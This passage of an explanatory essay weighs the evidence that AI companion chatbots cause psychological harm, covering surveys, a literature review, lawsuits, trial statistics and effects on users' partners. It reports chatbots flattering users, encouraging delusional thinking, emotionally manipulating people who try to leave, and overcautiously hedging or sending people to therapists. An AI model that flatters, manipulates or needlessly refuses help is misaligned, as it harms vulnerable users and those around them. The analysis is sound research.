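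To separate the two, researchers could measure well-being before people start using a companion and then follow them. Better still, they could randomly assign new users to a chatbot that invites confidences or one that doesn't. Even then, the result would concern disclosure. Zhang and colleagues relate well-being to how people used the chatbots, not to whether the replies were too flattering or too harsh, so the study provides no direct evidence about miscalibration.

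The wording became stronger as the result was reported. Stanford University (2026) described it as a correlation, but the title used by the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, suggests a cause: *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

### The paper on "severe negative outcomes"

In October 2026, the technology site Futurism published *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026), which reported on "new research" about serious psychological harm. The research was a paper by Maurich Novelli and colleagues, published in *JMIR Mental Health* on 10 September. The paper contains no new data, and its authors call it "a synthesis and interpretation of the extant literature".

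The headline is based on a sentence in which Maurich Novelli and colleagues link turning to chatbots for company or help with mental health to "severe negative outcomes", such as addiction-like attachment and cases of self-harm. They cite three works for this claim. One is the study by Zhang and colleagues, so counting the two papers as separate evidence would count one survey twice. The other two mainly concern what chatbots write. One examined companion apps that use emotional manipulation when people try to leave, and the other found that chatbots stigmatised mental illness and encouraged delusional thinking.

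Counts of publications also do not measure how many people were harmed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found nine articles that recognise the risk of harmful replies and nine that note that emotional dependence may resemble an addiction. Both counts could be the same whether the harm had reached fifty people or fifty thousand.

The paper's claims are more cautious than the headline. Maurich Novelli and colleagues distinguish mechanisms supported by direct evidence from their own untested ideas. They write that the risk is that AI amplifies existing vulnerabilities, not that it directly causes mental illness. Their sources also include evidence of benefit, such as a randomised trial in which a specially trained chatbot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety.

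An amplifier can still be a cause. Suppose a man has a predisposition to mania, has slept badly for a week, and talks to a chatbot that calls his plans historic. If he would have stayed well had any one of the three been absent, then all three contributed to his mania. Montag and Becker (2026) leave room for this in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* by asking for explanations with many factors instead of a single cause. Neither his earlier vulnerability nor his use of a chatbot is enough to show whether the chatbot contributed.

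### What courts have and haven't found

Lawsuits raise the same question for one person at a time. A civil court doesn't need a rate, but it usually has to decide whether the product probably contributed to the harm. Much of what newspapers report from these cases is allegation, defence or procedure:

| Case | What happened | What it establishes about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, 14, who had used Character.AI | Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case | Nothing either way, as the filings contain no admission of liability |
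| The suit over the death of Adam Raine, 16, who had used ChatGPT | OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT caused his death | One side's account |
| Seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 | Lawyers allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and other harm | Allegations |
| A federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself | In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case or put it on hold | That the case may proceed |

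JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) covers the dismissal of the Garcia case, and Fortune (2026) covers the terms of the companies' wider settlement with several families. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that the boy had shown risk factors for years and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both claims could be true and ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death, for the same reason as with the man who slept badly. The April ruling in the federal suit against OpenAI, described in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), was about whether the suit overlapped too much with others in state courts.

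A UK coroner ruled in 2022 that content on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, 14 (Help Net Security, *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*). In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (ABA Journal, *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*). These findings show that a court can hold a digital product partly responsible for psychological harm, but they concern social media and aren't evidence that a chatbot's replies had the same effect.

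Even a verdict against a chatbot company would settle only one case and would not show how often such harm occurs. The cases that reach the public are also unrepresentative. Chung (2026) reviewed news articles about psychiatric harm linked to generative AI and found that they concentrate on severe outcomes, especially suicides among young people. Milder harm, such as becoming slightly more isolated over a year, is unlikely to be reported in a newspaper or brought to court.

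### What an uneventful trial rules out

Claims of safety need the same four links, with the signs reversed. The trials that found no clear change in average well-being can't exclude rare disasters, and simple arithmetic shows why. If a severe event happens to each exposed person with probability $r$, the chance that $n$ people all escape it is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with seeing no events, at 95% confidence, solves

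$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A trial with 2,000 exposed people and no severe events excludes only rates above about 0.15%. Among 100 million users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. A trial would need about 300,000 participants to exclude rates above 1 in 100,000, which would still be 1,000 of those users.

Only people exposed to the feature count towards $n$. If 2,000 people are spread evenly over five doses of warmth, as in Kirk and colleagues' design, about 800 of them talk to a warm chatbot, and the limit for warmth rises to 0.37%. People who drop out don't count either. If 100 of the 2,000 stop answering and five of them are in hospital, the true rate is 0.25%, but the published count is zero.

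The limit also covers only the length of the trial. Following 2,000 people for four weeks gives about 153 person-years of exposure. If the risk is constant, observing no events in that time rules out only yearly rates above about 2%. The risk may well not be constant. Some of the people Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months, while a typical trial asks for a few minutes a day.

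What a trial can show about harm depends most on who takes part. Suppose all the risk falls on the 1% of users who are manic, suicidal or very isolated. A trial that recruited 2,000 users at random would include about 20 of them, and if none of the 20 came to harm, the result would rule out only rates of harm above 14% in that group. A trial that turns away people in crisis, often for good ethical reasons, can't rule out any rate of harm among them.

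Some harmful events also happen without chatbots, and the question is whether chatbots make them more common. If 0.1% of people had a psychiatric emergency over the study period without a chatbot and 0.2% with one, an evaluator would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No trial covered so far comes near that size, so researchers will probably have to study rare harm through routine records that link chatbot use to health outcomes, with consent. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of bad outcomes, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

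### Too little support can hurt as well

Most work on harm focuses on replies that are too agreeable. A reply can also do harm by challenging someone who is right, hedging about something clear, or sending a person to a therapist when she wanted an answer. If a chatbot tells a woman whose partner has threatened her that there are two sides to every story, she may stay with him because of it. Someone whose grief is ordinary may conclude from "please consider professional help" that something is wrong with her.

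A few users have described this. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a person who had shown strong emotion to a chatbot with safety rules and felt rejected: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people." *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* quotes a Reddit user who thought of ChatGPT as a close friend. After the system began to redirect her conversations to a newer model, she wrote, "she is not there anymore." According to *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, distress may be an expected response when a source of support suddenly disappears or gets worse.

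These accounts are as selective as the 19 chat logs and prove no more about causes or rates. A developer who accepts one kind and dismisses the other is being inconsistent.

The balance matters because crises are rare. Suppose 1,000 in every million conversations involve a crisis, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the rest. It refers 900 people who need help and 19,980 who don't, or about 22 needless referrals for every useful one. That may be worthwhile, since a useful referral might save a life and a needless one may only annoy. But the detector does more harm than good if a needless referral does more than about 1/22 as much harm as a useful one does good. An evaluator who never measures the harm of needless referrals will always recommend a more sensitive detector.

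Measuring harm requires an experiment. Researchers could give people with everyday problems either a referral to a therapist alone or a full answer that also mentions a therapist, then check two weeks later who had talked to anyone. Tests of flattery should also include messages from people who deserve agreement.

### People who never used the chatbot

Surveys of users can't detect harm to the people around them. A flattering reply may leave the woman feeling confident while her partner loses the chance to explain himself. In the *Science* study, people became less willing to repair a conflict with another person after being affirmed. The federal suit over the man who killed his mother alleges an extreme case of such harm.

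Suppose a reply style raises users' well-being by 0.10 standard deviations and lowers their partners' by 0.30. A trial that measures only the users will show a benefit, although the average across both people has fallen by 0.10. Help Net Security points out that partners, friends and family often cannot know that a chatbot influenced the user, so they are unlikely to report it.

An evaluator could recruit couples in which both partners consent, randomly assign a style of chatbot reply to one partner, and survey both. This would also provide the other partner's account, which makes it easier to judge whether the chatbot's replies were fair. The other partner's well-being score would still need interpretation. If a woman leaves a man who hits her, his well-being may fall, but that is no argument against the advice.

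### Three claims, rewritten

The OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026) classifies the survey of Character.AI users as an incident in which the use of chatbots "has directly led to psychological harm". It is an entry in a public database of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary, and the OECD asks readers not to treat such entries as its official view. The survey supports saying only that, among 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. One survey can't show whether the chatbots made them feel worse or whether they turned to chatbots because they felt bad.

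Futurism's headline was that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms, New Research Finds". This overstates the research, which reviewed earlier work and collected no new data. The researchers argue that chatbots can amplify existing mental health problems, but how often this happens is unknown.

The third claim is invented, but a company could easily make it: "Our chatbot is safe, because 2,000 people used it for a month and nobody came to serious harm." The trial would support this instead: "None of 2,000 adult volunteers had a severe event during a month of use. With 95% confidence, the monthly rate in people like them is at most about 0.15%. We did not study people in crisis, longer use, or effects on users' families."
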